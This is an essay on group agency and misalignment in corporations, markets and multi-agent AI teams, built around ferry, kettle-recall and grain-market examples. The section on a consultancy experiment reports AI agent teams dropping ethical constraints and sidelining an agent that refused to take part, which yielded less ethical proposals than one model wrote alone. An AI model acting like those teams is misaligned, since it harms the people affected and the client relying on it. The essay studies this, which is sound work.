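# Group agency and the alignment of corporations and multi-agent AI systems

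## What a group agent is and what a verdict of alignment says

Group agency is the capacity of an organized collective, such as a company, a court or a state, to hold beliefs and goals and to act on them as a single agent distinct from its members. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about the idea for centuries, mostly with corporations in mind. Alignment is a much newer term from artificial intelligence research. A system is aligned when its goals or behavior match some standard, usually what its makers intended, and misaligned when they do not. The two subjects are connected because developers now put AI agents to work in teams. An AI agent here is a language model that has a role and can act, for instance by sending messages or running code. If a team of these agents can be misaligned, we can ask whether a company or a market can be too.

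### Three harms that nobody sought

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. According to the British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, 193 people died. Nobody at the company wanted the ship to sink. The Law Commission, which proposes reforms of English law, recounts the legal aftermath in its report *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996). A judicial inquiry severely criticized the operator, P&O European Ferries, and found that no single individual had responsibility for safety. Prosecutors then charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed when the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants. Under the law of the time, a company could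 be guilty of manslaughter only if someone the court could "identify" with it was also guilty, and the evidence against every such person was insufficient.

The second harm is hypothetical and comes from an experiment. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built teams of language models with different roles, channels of communication and a common goal. Some teams were consultancies, in which managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a business proposal. One client was a regional bank that wanted a larger market presence and higher profit margins. (The real lender Countrywide Financial had achieved this through discriminatory lending and paid a large settlement over it.) No agent was assigned to do harm, yet on average the teams' work scored higher as a business proposal and lower on ethics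 than what the same model wrote alone. The transcripts suggest this happened because agents that worked on a narrow piece of the problem dropped the ethical constraints on the whole, and because when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. No real client received these proposals, so the harm is what they would have done if someone had adopted them.

In a stylized example of a market, the harvest fails in one district and the price of grain rises. Each merchant sells to the highest bidder, so what grain there is goes to a richer town. The poorest households in the district go hungry, although none of the merchants wanted anyone to starve.

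In the ferry case, the company may look misaligned, since no one person's failings seem to account for the disaster. In the consultancy case, the problem could be the individual models, the team as a whole, or the people who wrote the assignment. In the grain case, nothing may be misaligned, however bad the result. To decide, we need to know which of these things are agents and what we are claiming when we call one of them misaligned.

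### What makes a system an agent

Medieval lawyers faced an early version of the problem when they had to decide who owned the land and owed the debts of a monastery or town whose members came and went. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV treated such a body as a person by a fiction of law. In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French made the stronger claim that a corporation can be a moral person in its own right. A corporation has an internal decision structure, roughly an organization chart and rules for what counts as a corporate decision. French held that through this structure the acts of individuals become acts that the corporation itself intends.

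The version that most philosophers now start from is the one in *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes their strategy, they first say what any agent needs and then argue that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can have it. They name three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, states them this way. An agent is a system with

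- representational states, or "beliefs", which depict features of the environment as the system takes them to be;
- motivational states, or "desires", which depict features of the environment as the system would like them to be;
- a capacity to intervene in the environment on the basis of both, in pursuit of its desires and in line with its beliefs.

The quotation marks around "beliefs" and "desires" indicate that the definition is functionalist. A state counts as a belief because of how it guides the system, regardless of the material that realizes it.

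A person who wants milk, believes the shop closes at six, and walks faster to get there in time clearly meets the conditions. A thermostat arguably meets them too, since its sensor tracks the temperature, its dial sets a target, and it switches the heating on when the temperature drops below that target. List accepts that a thermostat might count as an agent in a very basic sense, but adds that viewing it as one is not very useful because a simple mechanical explanation is available.

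Suppose a ferry company forecasts how many passengers will cross next summer, sets a profit target in its budget, and charters ships and sets fares based on both. A clerk who privately thinks the forecast is too high still orders fuel for the number of sailings it implies. The forecast therefore guides the company's behavior as a belief would, even if the clerk disagrees with it.

The definition doesn't specify what a system must be made of, so it applies to machines on the same terms. List says that robots "can unproblematically qualify". Group agents and AI are parallel in that neither a company nor a robot is a living creature with a brain, and the agency of both depends on whether some of their states play the right roles. In a team of AI agents, each member may qualify as an agent and so may the team, but showing that the members qualify doesn't establish that the team does, or vice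 versa.

Agency in this sense doesn't require experience. The three conditions require only that a system pursue a target, which a company can do without feeling anything, so this section can leave open whether groups are conscious. List distinguishes awareness, which is access to information such as what the FBI has about a suspect, from conscious experience, which means there is something it is like to be the system. He thinks group agents can certainly have awareness. He argues tentatively that they lack conscious experience, relying on integrated information theory, an account of consciousness that he admits is still controversial. Another philosopher, Eric Schwitzgebel, has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Ordinary intuition seems to side with List, who cites a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz in which participants ascribed intentions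 to groups much more readily than conscious feelings.

### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an outsider can test whether a system has such states by trying to predict its behavior. The observer can predict what a thing will do from its present physical state and the laws of nature, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour set on its dial. The observer can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as rational. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and what it ought to want, given its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. If this works reliably and nothing simpler works as well, the thing is an agent for purposes of prediction.

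The stance suits groups because we can use it without knowing how they work inside. Suppose a rival cuts its fares to Dover. A forecaster who has never met anyone at the ferry company can reason that it knows about the cut, wants to keep its passengers, and will therefore lower its own fares or add crossings. If she instead based her prediction on the people inside the company, she would need to know what dozens of managers think and how they will deal with one another. Economists routinely predict what firms will do by treating them as having beliefs and goals. List remarks that corporations "often fit the model of homo economicus better" than most human beings do.

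The stance is too easy to adopt. It works on the thermostat, and a commentator can always say that the market "wants" lower interest rates. List's remark about the thermostat implies the restriction we need, which is that we learn something from the stance only where it does better than a mechanical account. Even then, successfully predicting a group's behavior from outside doesn't establish what inside the group produces the pattern, and List agrees that one still has to open the "black box" and examine the internal structure. Philosophers also disagree over whether predictive success makes a group agent real or merely a convenient way of speaking.

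### Crowds, strikes, companies and markets

When it starts to rain and pedestrians all open their umbrellas, we can say that "the crowd" did so, but this only summarizes what each person believed and did. List's example of a mere collection is the set of shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at a given moment. They lack the structure that a group would need to have beliefs or goals as a whole.

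Workers on strike are engaged in joint action, which is easy to mistake for group agency. Each stays out as part of a shared plan and might well go back if the others did. List stresses that joint action needs no single "centre" of belief and desire, because the intentions that explain it belong to the individuals.

Unlike the strike, the union that called it has officers, ballots and a rulebook, and after the strike it will turn to pensions or to an election. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit lists what a group needs, beyond acting jointly, to be an agent. It must act flexibly as its goals require, across varied scenarios. Its members must go along, intentionally if not always voluntarily, with the guidance of an authorized spokesperson or of a "constructed voice" (a position put together by the group's procedures). The group must thereby become able to make commitments and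 honor them. A court fits this description well, since it issues judgments as its own and has to take account of them in later cases, and so does a company that signs a ten-year lease.

It is harder to say whether the AI consultancy is a group agent. It has something like a spokesperson, because one agent, the communication director, writes the proposal on which the researchers grade the whole team. But the team exists to produce a single deliverable, and the experiment did not test whether it could keep a promise. The consultancy plausibly meets List's less demanding conditions for group agency, but it has not been shown to meet Pettit's. That verdict seems right for a system that may not exist after it finishes its assignment.

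The grain market belongs to none of these kinds. Sellers cut the price when grain stays unsold and raise it when stocks run out by noon. Repeated often enough, these adjustments push the price toward the level at which buyers take exactly what sellers offer, and push the grain toward whoever can pay that price. No trader has the market-clearing price as a goal, and neither does the market as a whole, although the reliable movement toward it can look like pursuit of a target. The market is therefore an agentless optimization process. Prices may represent scarcity, but that would satisfy only the first of List's conditions, because the market as a whole would still lack a motivational state. Borderline cases need sharper tests, partly because many traders in real markets are companies, which are themselves group agents.

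### The three parts of an alignment verdict

The claim that the ferry company was misaligned is incomplete without saying what it was misaligned with. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that to ask whether an AI system is aligned, one has to understand for whom, to what degree and according to what standard. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that working conceptions of alignment often differ on what people are trying to align, as well as on the properties it should have. A complete verdict therefore specifies the system being judged, the goal or conduct the speaker ascribes to it, and the standard the speaker is applying.

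A common definition of alignment covers an AI's goals, values and behavior, so a verdict of alignment can be about either goals or conduct. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research needs in AI safety, observes that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, and that alignment research therefore deals in practice with behavior. The same caution applies to companies. An inquiry can establish a company's conduct from records and testimony, for example that the ferry operator left nobody in charge of safety. The claim that it valued punctual sailings above its passengers' lives ascribes a ranking of goals to the company itself, so it presupposes that the company is an agent and needs much more evidence.

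The consultancy experiment shows that the same proposals can get different verdicts of alignment depending on the standard used. Shen and colleagues mainly tested Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published constitution. By "misalignment" they mean deviation from that document, and they do not claim to measure whether the teams are ethical in any broader sense. In an assignment about painkiller sales, proposals from the model on its own scored 5.16 on a seven-point ethics scale derived from the constitution, while proposals from the teams scored 3.42, excluding refusals. By that standard, the team is less aligned than the single model. If the standard is instead the client's request for profit, the ranking tends to reverse, because the teams did better on the business goals over the whole set of tasks.

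A verdict can also change depending on which system is judged. The finding just described is about the team's final product, so it doesn't show that every member was at fault or that every member was blameless. The researchers attribute part of the gap to agents that failed to correct others that had already strayed.

The outcome of the ferry trial depended on which system the court assessed. The company was charged, but the legal test required the court to find a guilty individual at the top, and when it found none, the company was acquitted. The Law Commission cites a commentator's warning that a company escapes liability more easily the more diffuse its structure is and the more power it delegates to semi-autonomous managers. The inquiry had examined the company's own arrangements and condemned them. The two results don't contradict each other, because the trial and the inquiry assessed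 different systems by different standards.

"The grain market is misaligned" is the hardest of the three to complete. We can define the system as the district's trade, describe what it did, which was to send food to the people with the most money, and pick a standard, such as the interests of the people who went hungry. But the market has no goal of its own that could depart from that standard, so the verdict can only be about conduct or results. People who say this often mean a different system, the government that could have bought grain for the district and did not. A government is one of List and Pettit's standard examples of a group agent.

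## How a group can come to hold beliefs and goals its members do not

When someone says that a company believes its own forecast, they may mean only that most of its managers do. The philosopher Anthony Quinton interpreted statements about group attitudes in general this way. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, quotes his example that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. If Quinton is right, a group has no attitudes of its own, and a judgment about the group is shorthand for a judgment about its members. To argue against this view, we need to show how a group's attitudes could differ from its members' even though the members do everything the group does.

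### How individual acts become a company's decision

A company's internal decision structure, as French calls it, is part of the answer, because its rules let anyone recognize which decisions are the company's own and made for the company's reasons.

Suppose a company sells electric kettles, and customers report that the handles come loose. When an engineer tells a friend that the kettles are defective, she is only giving her own opinion. She then writes the same sentence in a test report, her manager passes the report to the safety committee, and the committee votes to adopt it and records the result in its minutes. These people only wrote, read and raised their hands, but under the company's rules those acts amount to a finding by the company that its kettles are defective.

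French called an organization of this kind a conglomerate, and contrasted it with an aggregate such as a crowd. A conglomerate's identity consists of more than the identities of the people in it. He applied the point to politics after *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending. He rejected Justice Antonin Scalia's description of corporate speech as the speech of many individuals who associate in a common cause. In his view, a corporation doesn't speak for its employees or stockholders, because what it says has no necessary connection with what they believe or want.

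A company's decision structure alone doesn't show that the company can hold beliefs its members do not. It might have a rule that, on each question, it believes whatever most of its directors believe. Its beliefs would then follow theirs so closely that Quinton could still treat them as shorthand for the directors' beliefs. We need a reason why a sensible company could not keep to that rule.

### Three directors vote on a recall

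The kettle company's three directors, Adler, Bose and Costa, all accept its policy of recalling a product if and only if it is defective and a recall would fix it. Adler thinks the handles are faulty and that new ones would fix the problem. Bose also thinks the handles are faulty, but thinks the replacements use the same bad glue. Costa thinks the complaints come from people who dropped their kettles, though she is sure new handles would fix the fault if it were real.

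| | The product is defective | A recall would fix it | We should recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bose | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) |

If the board adopts the majority view on each question, it contradicts its own policy, even though every director is consistent. It concludes that the kettles are defective and that a recall would fix them, but also that it should not recall them. This happens because a different pair of directors forms the majority on each premise. Adler and Bose believe the kettles are defective, and Adler and Costa believe a recall would fix them. Only Adler believes both, so Bose and Costa oppose the recall.

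Each of the three directors can vote on the two premises in four ways, which makes 64 combinations for the board, and six of them produce this clash. If every combination were equally likely, the clash would occur slightly less than one time in ten. Real directors don't vote at random, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the problem in courts with several judges. A court must hold a defendant liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges can accept each of these points while a different majority rejects liability. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, argued that the same problem arises in promotions committees, political parties, companies bound by policies their shareholders endorsed,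 and any other group that has to justify its decisions with reasons. They call it the discursive dilemma, because the group has to choose between following its members on every question and holding a rational set of views overall.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with another rule will not solve the board's problem if the new rule shares three features of majority voting.

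A group of *n* people, where *n* is at least two, judges a set X of propositions. X contains at least P, Q and their conjunction P∧Q, along with the negation of each proposition in it. In the recall case, P is "the product is defective", Q is "a recall would fix it", and the policy makes "we should recall" equivalent to P∧Q. Φᵢ is the set of propositions that person *i* accepts. The theorem assumes that each person's set is complete (for every proposition in X, she accepts it or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever in X follows from the rest). An aggregation function F takes these sets and returns the group's set: F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = Φ. The conditions on F are as follows.

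- **Universal domain.** F must return a result for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed individual sets. The board can't exclude a split just because it is awkward.
- **Anonymity.** Reordering the people makes no difference: F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = F(Φσ(1), …, Φσ(n)) for every permutation σ. If Adler and Costa exchanged all their opinions, the board's position would stay the same.
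- **Systematicity.** Let δᵢ(φ) be 1 if person *i* accepts φ and 0 if she doesn't. There must be a single function *f* such that, for every proposition φ, the group accepts φ exactly when *f*(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1. Only the votes on the recall may decide the recall, and whatever level of support establishes the defect must also be enough for the recall.

The theorem is that no F meets all three conditions and always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

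The recall table contains most of the proof. Under systematicity and anonymity together, the group's judgment on a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. P, Q and ¬(P∧Q) each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because P and Q together imply P∧Q. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept P∧Q, which implies P, although it has not accepted P. For larger groups with an odd number of members, we add people in pairs, one who accepts P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the argument still works. With an even number, the group can split equally between P∧Q and its negation, and it must then accept both or neither.

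The argument also applies to voting rules other than simple majority. A two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule and even a rule that sides with the minority all satisfy the three conditions, so each must sometimes leave the group with gaps or contradictions.

A group's judgments can also be inconsistent when its members estimate numbers instead of answering yes-or-no questions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who forecast productivity per worker, the number of workers and GDP. Each expert's GDP forecast is the product of their other two forecasts. But the median forecasts are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median GDP forecast is €2,900 billion. The averages are inconsistent too, because they imply a GDP of about €3,090 billion while the average GDP forecast is about €3,016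 billion. A company that forecasts passenger numbers, fares and revenue could have the same problem.

Dietrich and List prove a new impossibility theorem for such cases. It applies whenever at least three questions are connected so that a set of answers to them can be inconsistent even though every smaller selection of those answers is consistent. They keep universal domain, anonymity and consistency, but replace systematicity with conditions that look weaker. One of these, independence, requires the group's answer to each question to depend only on individual answers to that question. They regard independence as one of the more contestable conditions. It is hard to see why a panel's GDP forecast should ignore what its members think about productivity and employment. But a rule that violates independence can reward members for misreporting their views.

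### What the board believes under each procedure

The conditions can't all hold, so a group that wants a coherent position has to give one up or accept some gaps, and that choice determines what the group believes.

| Procedure | Defective? | Would a recall fix it? | Recall? | Who disagrees with the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bose on the remedy and the recall; Costa on the defect and the recall |
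| Vote on the conclusion only | No view | No view | No | Adler on the recall |
| Keep to past decisions (it rejected a recall, then accepted the defect) | Yes | No | No | Adler on the remedy and the recall; Costa on the defect and the remedy |
| Delegate everything to Costa | No | Yes | No | Adler on the defect and the recall; Bose on the defect and the remedy |

**Premise-based voting** gives up systematicity, because the group votes only on the premises and deduces the conclusion from them. The board can then explain its decision to a regulator, but it orders a recall that two of its three directors oppose. It is also difficult to decide which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that nothing independently marks them as premises, and one person's premise may be another's conclusion. A director who is surer that a recall is wrong than that the handles are sound will want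 to reason backwards from "no recall" and reject a premise.

**Conclusion-based voting** gives the majority the outcome it wants on the recall, but the board can't explain its decision. Bose thinks a recall wouldn't work and Costa thinks nothing is wrong with the kettles, but a majority rejects each of these reasons. The board also couldn't tell the regulator whether the kettles are defective.

**Priority to past decisions** matters most for groups that last. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will raise defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier announcements affect that decision regardless of what its members want. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes a formal version, Peleg and Zamir's sequential majority procedure, in which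 the group takes questions in a fixed order and votes on each unless its earlier answers determine the result.

In the kettle case, the result of this procedure depends on the order in which the board takes the three questions. In two of the six possible orders, the recall comes last and the board must approve it. In the other four, the board rejects the recall and then has to deny whichever premise it reaches last. So whoever writes the agenda can decide, without changing any director's opinion, whether the company recalls its kettles and, if it doesn't, whether its official reason is that they are safe or that a recall wouldn't help.

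**Delegation** gives up anonymity. In its pure form, one person's judgments become the group's. List and Pettit think a milder version is common, in which a company's directors have implicit authority to keep its judgments coherent, but their decisions can be appealed and, as a last resort, shareholders can revolt. Companies also delegate by topic. The engineering department might rule on the defect and the service department on the remedy, with a recall following automatically if both say yes. The company could then recall its kettles before anyone had considered the whole case. This arrangement is closer to French's picture of a decision structure than a vote by show of hands is.

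A group can also avoid the problem by requiring more agreement before it takes a view. If it has *k* questions to settle and accepts a proposition only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it, the propositions it accepts will always be consistent. With three questions, support must exceed two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject any given proposition the group accepts, so at least one member accepts all of them, and they are consistent because her views are. But on a board of three the rule requires unanimity, and Adler, Bose and Costa would have no collective view on anything.

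Discussion may help by changing the votes. If Bose persuades Costa that the new handles use the same glue, the majorities become "defective", "a recall wouldn't fix it" and "no recall", which fit together. The directors can still disagree on some questions, as long as they can line up in one order so that, on each question, all the yes votes are at one end. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle, here Bose, is then on the majority side of every question, so the majority view is the same as hers.

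In a **feedback stage**, the group votes provisionally, checks whether the results fit together and, if they don't, reconsiders. Suppose the company secretary tells the directors that they have accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion. They could order the recall after all, or keep the rejection and give up a premise, an option that List and Pettit note groups often have. Costa might concede the point about the glue for the record, since she thinks the kettles are fine anyway. The minutes would then give Bose's position as the board's, even though Costa still privately disagrees with him about the defect and the remedy. Another board with the same opening votes might repair the inconsistency differently, so no formula can predict the outcome from those votes alone.

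### A goal that nobody holds

In the recall case so far, every complete position the board could reach matches one director's. Premise-based voting gives Adler's position, and the two complete positions that reject a recall are Bose's and Costa's. A follower of Quinton could therefore say that the board has just sided with one of its members, but that reply fails when there is a third premise. Suppose the policy also requires that the company can afford the recall, and Adler thinks it can't.

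| | Defective | A recall would fix it | We can afford it | We should recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bose | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (0–3) |

If the board votes on the premises, it orders a recall that every director thinks is a mistake. List and Pettit give the same table of votes for employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities of the workers accept that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they can bear the loss of pay, but every worker opposes giving up the rise.

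These are judgments about what to do, so they also explain how a group can come to have goals. Once the board has decided, staff book lorries, set money aside and write to customers. To predict what they will do next, we have to treat the company as wanting its kettles back, because asking each director what they wanted would lead us to the wrong prediction.

### Dependence without reduction

List and Pettit take this as evidence that a group agent is autonomous, but they still think the group's attitudes come only from its members.

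Both can be true, as a second board shows. On this board, Adler thinks as before, but Bose and Costa both hold that the kettles are sound and that a recall would fix a defect if there were one. The votes on the recall itself are the same on both boards, one in favor and two against. But with premise-based voting, the original board recalls the kettles and the second doesn't, because a majority of the second board denies the defect. The directors' views on the recall are therefore not enough to determine the board's view. We also need their views on the other questions and the procedure that combines them. Together, these settle the board's conclusion, which can't change unless something changes among the members or in how they work together.

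In such a case, philosophers say that facts about the group supervene on facts about individuals. Critics infer that anything we attribute to the group, including responsibility, must reduce to something about the individuals. List denies that this follows. A person's actions depend on her visual cortex, cerebellum and muscles, but she is the one who performs them. He adds that she would still be the one acting even if an artificial agent took over the work of her cerebellum. He also quotes the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that we can't represent an organized group as member M and member N and member Q, because a description of the group has to include their method of deciding.

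List argues that if members are responsible for a group's decision only when they knowingly voted for it, then no member is responsible when premise-based voting yields a result that every member opposed. This criterion may be wrong, since the members knowingly voted for the premises and accepted the procedure.

I think the dilemma shows less than the comparison with a person suggests. It shows that a group's attitude can differ from that of most of its members, but not that every system with such a gap is an agent. A bank's scoring formula could combine three loan officers' ratings and reject an applicant all three would accept, and we wouldn't say the formula believed anything. The kettle company is a better candidate because its conclusions guide what it does next and constrain what it can consistently decide later. A feedback stage strengthens the case, since people then adjust the company's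 judgments to make them fit together, much as a person does when she notices that two of her opinions conflict.

### The same vote with three AI agents

The theorem doesn't depend on who or what votes, and Dietrich and List mention AI agents among the sources whose inputs a group may need to combine. Suppose the kettle company gives its complaints file to three language-model agents and asks each the original three yes-or-no questions. One answers as Adler did, one as Bose did and one as Costa did, and a short program counts the answers.

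If the program takes a majority on every question, it reports that the kettles are defective, that a recall would fix them and that the company should not recall them. Another agent that reads only the line about the defect may halt production, while one that reads only the line about the recall leaves the kettles with customers. If the program instead takes a majority only on the two premises and derives the decision from them, it starts a recall that two of the three agents advised against. An evaluator who had tested each agent alone on "should we recall?" would have predicted no recall. The difference comes from a line of code whose developer may never have thought of it as a choice about what the team believes.

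Developers do use simple counting. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes majority voting as one of the most straightforward ways to combine agents' outputs. Some of the systems it surveys average numerical scores, some weight votes by confidence, and one has representatives carry the majority view of nested groups upward. A counterpart to delegation appears in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), which includes instructions for a "representative agent" to integrate its peers' answers into a single coherent conclusion. Given the three answers about the kettles, such an agent could reach a coherent conclusion by ordering the recall or by rejecting either premise, and the instruction to be coherent doesn't specify which.

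*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes a different approach, which is to find where the agents' reasoning diverges and examine the evidence there. For the kettles, that would mean checking the glue and the complaints. Like premise-based voting, this gives the agents' reasons priority over a count of their final answers, but it settles a disputed premise by evidence instead of a vote, so a lone agent can prevail.

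That method was proposed because language models often make the same mistakes, since they share training data and influence one another. Dietrich and List prove a reassuring result about large groups, but it assumes that members judge independently. If they do, are equally reliable, and on each question each have a better than even chance of not guessing too high, and also of not guessing too low, the median judgment (on a yes-or-no question, the majority) becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The chance of inconsistency then shrinks toward zero, because the truth is consistent. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. Three copies of one model violate independence badly. They may rarely produce the recall pattern, but only because they rarely disagree, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

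Letting the agents talk before they answer is the closest equivalent to a feedback stage, and the evidence for it is mixed. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reached better collective judgments by deliberating than aggregation alone could produce, but limits this claim to models from different families. Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) is less encouraging about questions of value. Using 1,980 runs in which five agents discussed topics from citizens' assemblies, Flechtner measured intersubjective consistency, which is roughly whether participants who agree about the considerations also agree about what to do. The gains were small, varied by topic, and came mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones.

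A group can also become coherent by losing information during discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gave groups of agents cases that a model had judged correctly when it had all the evidence. After discussion, the groups' final judgments were wrong in 19.2% of these cases, and the paper attributes such errors to facts that dropped out of the discussion. The agents' majority positions also stayed close to the answers the underlying model gave when asked directly. In the kettle example, the team would stop mentioning the test report, agree that nothing is wrong and vote consistently against a recall.

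## Whether group agents are real or a way of speaking

If the three directors of a kettle company vote separately on each premise of the case for a recall, the board can order a recall that all three oppose. Realists about group agency conclude from cases like this that the company is an agent as literally as its directors are. Eliminativists reply that "the company decided" is a convenient way of talking about people, and that once those people are described fully enough, the company's own beliefs explain nothing further. Both sides accept that a company consists only of individuals organized in a certain way, so they can agree on every fact about who said what in the boardroom and still disagree about whether the company believes anything.

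### The argument from explanation

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compresses the realist case into two premises and a conclusion:

1. We cannot make sense of what certain organized collectives do unless we treat them as agents.
2. If we cannot explain a thing's behavior without attributing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.
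3. We therefore have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are agents.

List supports the claim about explanation with examples from social science. Economists model a firm as a rational actor, and scholars of international relations often model the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as two strategic players in a game. His remark that firms can fit the rational-actor model better than people do also supports the claim. A shopkeeper closes early for her daughter's birthday and undercharges her friends, while a supermarket chain has a pricing department to prevent such undercharging. If we call the shopkeeper an agent even though the model fits her loosely, it is odd not to call the chain one when the model fits it closely.

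The step from explanation to existence relies on what philosophers call the naturalistic ontological attitude. To find out what exists in some domain, we should look at what our best scientific theories of it must posit. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields on these grounds. The justification is provisional because a theory may turn out to be wrong, or we may have special reason to distrust it. It also applies only to some collectives, because attributing agency to a mere crowd explains nothing extra. In List's view, disagreement inside a group doesn't count against its agency as long as an observer still needs that agency to explain what the group does overall.

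### Bose votes against his own belief

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues that we can explain what a group does without treating it as an agent. Like List and Pettit, he holds that we should attribute no more mind to a system than we need to understand its behavior. He grants that majority votes can be inconsistent and that a board must sometimes adopt a position few of its members hold. But he denies that this gives the board itself control over its judgments, because the directors know how it will combine their votes and can vote accordingly.

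In the original recall vote, honest votes on the premises commit the board to a recall that Bose and Costa oppose. Bose accepts that the kettles are defective but not that a recall is the right remedy. He expects this result, so he says no when the chair asks whether the kettles are defective.

| | Privately wants a recall? | Vote: defective? | Vote: would a recall fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
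| Bose | No | No (he believes yes) | No |
| Costa | No | No | Yes |
| Board | Derives "no recall" | No (1–2) | Yes (2–1) |

Bose's false vote is enough to block the recall, as Bose wanted. The company's official position is now that its kettles are sound, though Adler and Bose both believe they are not. Costa could also have blocked the recall alone, by denying that new handles would help. If she and Bose both misreport their views, the board rejects both premises, although a majority privately accepts each of them.

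Whether Bose lies depends on what he cares about most. If he mainly wants the defect in the minutes, so that the company can sue its glue supplier, he votes honestly and the recall goes ahead. Now suppose the board votes only on the recall. If Bose mainly wants to prevent it, he votes no and it fails. If he mainly wants the defect on record, he votes yes, because the company recalls only defective products. The recall then passes with Adler's support.

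So the result follows Bose's priorities under either procedure. This matters because List and Pettit's best evidence that a group has a mind of its own was that the same opinions can produce different decisions under different procedures. Moen replies that the members' preferences explain the decision once we allow for how they respond to the procedure. Whoever sets the agenda has even more control, and Moen thinks we can often understand the outcome as something that person constructed.

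Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible outcomes, any voting procedure short of dictatorship will sometimes let a voter gain by voting dishonestly. Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for judgments. List and Pettit suggest that a group could instead develop a culture in which members approve of honest votes and disapprove of tactical ones. Moen doubts this would work, because the members would have to know one another's real opinions, and directors who like the result of a tactical vote have little reason to disapprove of it.

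Moen shows that boards can work this way, but the theorems don't establish how often directors vote dishonestly. To vote tactically, Bose needs to know the procedure and guess how the others will vote, and much of what a company does is never voted on by people who know that much. The objection is weaker still for some teams of AI agents. A language model can't vote tactically if it answers one yes-or-no question and has no information about how a program will combine its answer with others.

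His explanation also covers only how the company reached its finding. To predict what the staff will do next, such as keep the line running and contest customers' claims, we still need the official finding rather than Bose's private opinion.

Moen gives a harder case for the realist. Suppose all three directors have read the test report and know the handles are faulty, but two of them vote "not defective" to avoid a recall. An outsider who takes the intentional stance expects the company to accept such clear evidence, and she can't understand the denial until she looks at the directors' motives. People also talk themselves into convenient beliefs, so a motivated error alone doesn't rule out agency. But here the motives belong to two directors, and we find them only by looking at the directors individually.

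List and Pettit compare explaining a company through its members to explaining a person through her neurons. Moen replies that directors, unlike neurons, are strategic agents. Rovane (2014) also criticizes List and Pettit, but as a realist about group agents. She calls it "unstable and untenable" to combine realism about groups with the view that human beings are the natural persons. In her view, rational unity always takes effort and will, and it can exist in a group, in a whole human life or in part of one. If she is right, Bose's maneuver shows that this board lacks rational unity, like a person in deep conflict with herself, but a better-run board may still have it.

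### Acting together without a further agent

Most of what happens in a company is cooperation rather than voting, so an eliminativist has to explain that too. The American philosopher Michael Bratman offers a way to do it. Suppose two people paint a house together. Each intends that they paint it, each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, their detailed plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. If one insists on red all over and the other on blue, their plans don't fit, and they have no shared intention even though each intends that they paint the house. The shared intention consists of the painters' individual intentions interlocking in this way, so Bratman doesn't need a further agent to hold it.

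We can describe the recall in the same way. The logistics manager and the head of the call centre each intend that the two of them get the kettles back, partly through the work of the other's department. Their interlocking intentions explain why the lorries arrive where the customers have been told to expect them.

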